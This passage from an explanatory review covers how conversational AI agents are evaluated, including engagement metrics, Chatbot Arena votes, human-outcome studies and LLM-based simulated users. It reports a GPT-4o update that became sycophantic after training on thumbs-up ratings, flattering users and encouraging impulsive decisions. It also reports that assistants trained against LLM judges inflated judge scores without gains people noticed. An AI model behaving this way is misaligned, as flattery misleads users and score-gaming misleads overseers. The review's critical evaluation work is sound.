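Neither measure shows whether users were better off. The filter favours any reply that gets an answer. If Marta says good night, "Wait, don't you want to hear my secret?" will probably do better than "Sleep well", and a month of such replies could raise both measures. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), also about Chai's agents, acknowledges that retention may not match what developers are interested in, but its alternative, the average time users spend in the app, has the same weakness.

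Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations*, studied which qualities make people return to a dialogue agent. They compared 53 pairs of models on a public role-play service. In each pair, one model had kept more of its new users than the other on at least six of seven days. The researchers measured nine features in 1,000 conversations per model. Some were counts, such as reply length and variety of words, and GPT-4 judged others, including empathy and agreement with the character's biography. Longer replies went with higher retention. How faithfully the agent played its character mattered little, although consistency with a persona is among the qualities dialogue researchers have worked on most.

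Zhang and colleagues did not vary the features experimentally, so models that are better in other ways may just happen to write longer replies. Their selection rule is also fairly loose. If two models were equally good, one would still beat the other on at least six days out of seven about 12% of the time, so some of the 53 differences may be due to chance if they tested many pairs.

Smith and colleagues point out that other researchers can seldom repeat experiments on live users, and that what users want from a product may not be what the researchers set out to study.

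### Votes and thumbs-up

Preference votes fall between ratings and behaviour. The best-known collection is Chatbot Arena, a public website described by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any message and gets replies from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one model or declares a tie, and learns the names only afterwards. The site turns the votes into a score R for each model, so that the probability of model A beating model B is

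P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 70-point lead wins about 60% of the time. The voters rate replies to their own questions, which is an advantage over paid readers. But they are volunteers, they choose what to ask, and they often can't tell whether a confident answer is correct. The site's operators found that longer and more heavily formatted replies win more votes, and they added a ranking that adjusts for this.

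Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a more damaging criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, that some companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. They counted 27 such versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models. Choosing the highest score inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 equal versions and a standard error of 10 points on each score, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. The operators disputed parts of the analysis, but the bias follows from the arithmetic. Its size depends on how many votes each version received and how much the versions really differed.

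OpenAI had a related problem with its own users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model had done well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its manner felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

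The users in the trial were right about their own preferences, since people often do like a reply that agrees with them. But a vote or a thumbs-up records that liking within seconds, before anyone can find out whether the advice was good. If Marta writes that she is thinking of quitting her job to follow her sister, she may give an enthusiastic reply a thumbs-up, but the reply may look much worse months later.

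### Does the user get a better result?

To find out whether an agent helps people, researchers have to give them a task and see how well they do it with the agent. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues had people use four language models for five kinds of task, including conversation, crosswords and answering questions. The model that did best alone was not always the one that people did best with or liked most.

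In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took multiple-choice questions from a standard examination, which researchers normally give directly to a model, and had people answer them with the model's help in conversation. The model's accuracy when tested alone did not predict the accuracy of people who used it, and the gap between the two differed across mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Testing the model directly assumes that the user passes on the whole question and accepts the answer, but in practice people paraphrase, ask about only one part or rely on what they already think.

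*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) found a much larger gap. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

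| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Compared with the control group | no better | no better |

The models had the knowledge, but users didn't get its full benefit in conversation. People left out symptoms, as users do when they reveal a request in pieces, and they did not always take up the right suggestion when a model made it. A newer model that asks about the missing symptoms might do better than the study's 2024 models. Testing it on the full description would barely show that improvement, because the 2024 models already scored 95% at naming conditions that way.

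## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Live conversations take a lot of people's time, so researchers have tried to replace the person in the conversation as well as the rater. Early attempts had agents talk to themselves or to each other. Most researchers now use a user simulator, usually a large language model.

### Agents that talk to themselves

Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, trained twelve small agents on film scripts or Reddit conversations, and had people chat with each one and rate it. They then had each agent hold 100 conversations of ten turns with itself, feeding each reply back in as the next message. They automatically measured features of these conversations, such as their emotional tone, how close neighbouring messages were in meaning, and how many questions they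 contained. They combined the features into a score using linear regression, with the weights for each agent fitted to people's ratings of the other eleven.

Across the twelve agents, the score had a Pearson correlation above 0.7 with people's ratings of quality, while earlier automatic metrics were below 0.5. With so few agents, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The agents' conversations with themselves could be very odd. In one, the agent asks how to deal with people and answers that it has been on Reddit for a long time. The score probably reflects an agent's general habits more than its ability to follow a conversation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues advise against using it directly as a training reward when the agent writes both sides.

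Smith and colleagues got fairly similar preferences from agents' conversations with themselves and with people. They still recommend some scepticism about self-conversations, because no person guides them.

In *Spot The Bot*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) had different agents talk to each other. They mixed these conversations with human ones and asked crowdworkers to label each speaker as human, bot or unsure. An agent wins when its label is more human than its partner's. For PersonaChat, different workers saw the first two, three or five exchanges, so the researchers could also estimate how long each agent lasted before someone spotted it. Agents whose replies made sense generally lasted longer, while how specific the replies were mostly made no difference.

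Labelling a conversation took about 25 seconds, and holding one with an agent took two to four minutes. Deriu and colleagues estimate that comparing five agents takes 160 minutes with their method and 20,000 minutes with live conversations. The second figure seems ten times too high, since 100 four-minute conversations with each of five agents take 2,000 minutes. By that count, the method is still about twelve times as fast.

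The ranking only partly matched the one from live conversations. Lost in Conversation, the winner of ConvAI2, again did well. But Hugging Face's agent, which had come second, lost 77% of its comparisons with the contest's simple baseline agent. The difference may come from the question raters were asked, since seeming human and being enjoyable are different qualities, or from the lack of a human participant in the conversations.

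### How a user simulator works

An agent talking to itself has no purpose, while a simulated user has a goal. The simplest simulator is a prompt, such as this invented one:

> You are Marta. Your sister has moved to Lisbon, and you want to visit her in May for under €150. You can't leave before the 9th. Write one short message at a time. Mention the date only if the agent asks or suggests an earlier one. When you have found a flight or given up, write STOP.

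A program sends the model's message to the agent, adds the agent's reply to the conversation, and has the model write Marta's next message. This continues until the model writes STOP or the conversation reaches a maximum length. The agent never sees the prompt, because if it knew everything Marta knows, it could answer at once without a conversation.

The alternative is to train a model on messages that real users wrote. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did this with the WildChat conversations. They used one language model to summarise each user's goal, then trained another to write the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far.

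A simulator can also rate the conversation, as a person does in a live evaluation. The final score can then be wrong because the simulator talks differently from people or because it rates differently. Suppose people give an agent 3.4 out of 5 after talking to it. A judge that reads the same conversations gives them 3.9, and it gives the agent's conversations with a simulator 4.3. The judge's higher ratings account for 0.5 of the 0.9 difference, and the simulator's behaviour accounts for the other 0.4. A developer who has only the 4.3 can't tell that it is too high or why.

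### People and simulators on the same tasks

In τ-bench, a well-known test, an agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop, and a program then checks whether the database records are correct. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer instead, with three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. Then 31 models played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

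The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose models in that role, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The table shows how GPT-4o's messages differed from people's.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
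| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The real user took eight turns, typing a name and postcode, getting an error, trying again and not being sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent picked the wrong flight booking. The real user replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking. The second example supports the critics of Laban and colleagues, who had objected that simulated users don't correct mistakes as people would.

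The people in this study were also acting, and a customer who has really lost money may be less patient. The researchers had GPT-5 remove conversations in which participants played their part badly. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If it tended to reject messier conversations, real customers differ from simulators even more than the table suggests.

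GPT-5.1's ratings also differed from those of the people who had taken part in the conversations. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale and gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. These are errors in judging real conversations, so a more realistic simulated customer wouldn't remove them. The database check couldn't replace asking people either, since participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful.

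Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, success rates and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, the similarity is twice the smaller value divided by the sum of the simulated and real users' values, so GPT-4o's politeness gets 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or 48%. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were often no better at simulating users. For example, the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, compared with 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

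A simulated customer whose style is unrealistic can apparently still give a fair estimate of how often an agent succeeds, which the single number doesn't show. GPT-4o was among the less realistic models in style. But when the researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o and with people differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 between groups of people.

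In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also compared simulators with people on τ-bench, using the retail tasks and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Compared with real users, simulators made the agent look weaker on hard tasks and stronger on moderately difficult ones. They matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well, so a developer who tests only with simulators could easily fail to notice that an agent serves these users badly.

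### Do simulators rank agents as people do?

Simulators are unlikely to raise every agent's success rate equally, so developers who rely on them may not choose the best agent. An agent that is good at getting details out of terse customers gains little when a simulated customer volunteers them, while a less skilful agent gains a lot. Zhou and colleagues had people talk to only one agent, so their study can't show how much this matters.

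In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which crowdworkers either solved a maths problem with an AI tutor or wrote a document, such as a letter or blog post, with an AI assistant. Each conversation was with one of nine language models, and the crowdworker rated it from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in the same tasks, and a separate GPT-4o judge rated the results. Some simulators were given only the task. Others also had a profile of the real user, covering for example how long their messages were, how often they asked for clarification, and what they knew about the problem.

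The table gives Spearman correlations with people's ratings. Each of the 27 groups pairs one of the nine models with one of three difficulty levels or one of three document types.

| Ratings compared with people's | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge on people's own conversations, 27 groups | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Simulated users without a profile, 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulated users with a profile, 27 groups | 0.77 | 0.70 |
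| Simulated users with a profile, single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Simulated users without a profile, nine models | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Simulated users with a profile, nine models | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The first row shows how well the judge does when it reads what people actually wrote. The other rows also include the simulator's errors. Profiles recovered much of the loss across the 27 groups, but they didn't improve the ranking of the nine maths tutors, which was already close to people's. Part of the gain may come from recognising which problems were harder, which doesn't help anyone choose a tutor.

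The profiles also had an unfair advantage, because GPT-4o derived each one from the same real conversation that was later compared with the simulated conversation. Frustration mentioned in a profile may therefore reflect a bad tutor and not only the user's character. The researchers used the same data to pick the best of several kinds of profile, which probably inflates the results a little more.

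For documents, the simulation's ranking of the nine models matched people's poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.37, though with so few models the confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. People's average ratings for seven of the models fell between 8.45 and 8.82, so much of the order among those seven may be luck. The Pearson correlation was 0.93, mainly because both people and the simulation put Microsoft's weak Phi-3 models at the bottom.

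The correlations for single conversations are also low partly because users' ratings vary. When two people wrote the same kind of document on the same topic with the same model, their ratings differed by more than a point in 42% of pairs. Outcomes were hard to predict too. The best simulator had an F1 score of 0.67, averaged over right and wrong answers, for predicting whether the user ended up with the right answer in maths. Random guesses in the right proportions would score about 0.5.

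Suh and colleagues found a clearer case of a misleading ranking. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy practised with. One copy practised with a model prompted to act as a user, and another with the model trained on WildChat users. Language models provided the reward by judging the conversations. Then 283 people each wrote a text with two of the assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better reply at every turn.

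| Who talked to the assistant | Before training | Practised with the prompted user | Practised with the trained user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted user (judges' score, 0–100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Trained user (judges' score, 0–100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| People (choices won against the untrained assistant) | 50% by definition | 50.6% | 58.1% |

In tests with the prompted user, the two trained assistants scored equally well, and both scored far higher than before training. People saw no improvement in the assistant trained with the prompted user, and they preferred the other trained assistant 57.3% of the time. Tests with the trained user ranked the two assistants correctly. But the one trained with the prompted user still scored 12 points higher than the untrained assistant, a gain people didn't see. The judges probably contributed to this error, because the assistants had learned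 to get high scores from them.

The study tested only small assistants, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the participants did only writing tasks. In a separate automatic test on coding and mathematics, Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between the two trained assistants, so the choice of simulator may matter less for tasks with a right answer.

### What makes a simulator better

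A prompted simulator tends to write like an assistant because developers trained the model to be one. In maths tutoring, Dou and colleagues' basic simulator averaged 90 words per message, while people averaged 16. Giving it a range of message lengths cut its average to 21. The most useful profiles described how the user interacts, such as whether they ask for clarification and how they respond to corrections. Spelling and punctuation mattered little. As profiles grew more detailed, the model followed fewer of the instructions about interaction.

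A simulator that writes more realistic messages doesn't always give more useful ratings. For maths, a judge could barely tell one of Dou and colleagues' simulators from real users, but its ratings matched people's less well (0.63) than those of a simulator that was easier to recognise (0.77).

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the faults they had found by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, politeness fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and expressions of emotion became rarer. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

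Training on real users' messages seems more promising, but the evidence conflicts. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, simulators trained this way beat every prompted version, including those that began with a real user's first message or had a random personality. A larger model helped only if it had this training. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, four models trained to imitate people did worse than most ordinary ones, and one sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. These four were probably too weak to follow τ-bench's detailed instructions about orders and bookings, whereas a simulated user who wants a blog post needs only a broad goal. A developer who needs a simulator for complicated tasks may therefore have to train a larger model, or accept a prompted one and measure its errors.

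### Checking a simulator against a few people

The practical case for simulators is strong. Dou and colleagues paid people $5.33 for a maths conversation, and the simulated version cost $0.09. They could also give 18 models the same problems and the same simulated users, which is impossible with people, whose moods and questions change. Simulators don't tire in long conversations, and nobody has to talk to an unfinished agent that might say something harmful. But the simulation hardly distinguished most of the models in document writing, where 17 of the 18 got average ratings between 8.82 and 9.10.

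Zhou and colleagues recommend testing many agents with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from every area. The size of that set depends on the error the developer wants to detect. If the simulated success rate comes from so many conversations that its own uncertainty is negligible, she needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / g²

conversations with people, where p is their success rate and g is the gap she wants to detect. With a success rate of 64% and a gap of 14 points, like the largest one in τ-bench, n is about 90. For a gap of 5 points it is about 720.

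Confirming a simulator's ranking with real users can take hundreds of conversations. If the simulator gives agent A a success rate of 74% and agent B 64%, an evaluator needs about 330 conversations with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large among real users. With a smaller budget, she can check whether real users and the simulator agree about agents whose success rates differ widely, and treat close results from the simulator as undecided.

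Researchers should have users rate their own conversations with the agent, then run the LLM judge on both these and the simulated conversations. Comparing the judge's scores with the users' ratings shows the judge's errors, and comparing its scores for real and simulated conversations shows the simulator's errors. If researchers use some real conversations to improve the simulator's prompt, they need others, from different users and tasks, to test it. Otherwise, the simulator may only imitate the people whose conversations were used to improve the prompt.

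Running several simulators is an easy extra check. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, replacing the prompted user with the trained one was enough to reveal which assistant was weaker. But simulators built on similar models may be patient and polite in the same ways, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suh and colleagues also warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes. A simulator that matched people's reactions to the old assistant may not match their reactions to a new one that asks more questions, so the developer has to compare the simulator with people again after a major change.
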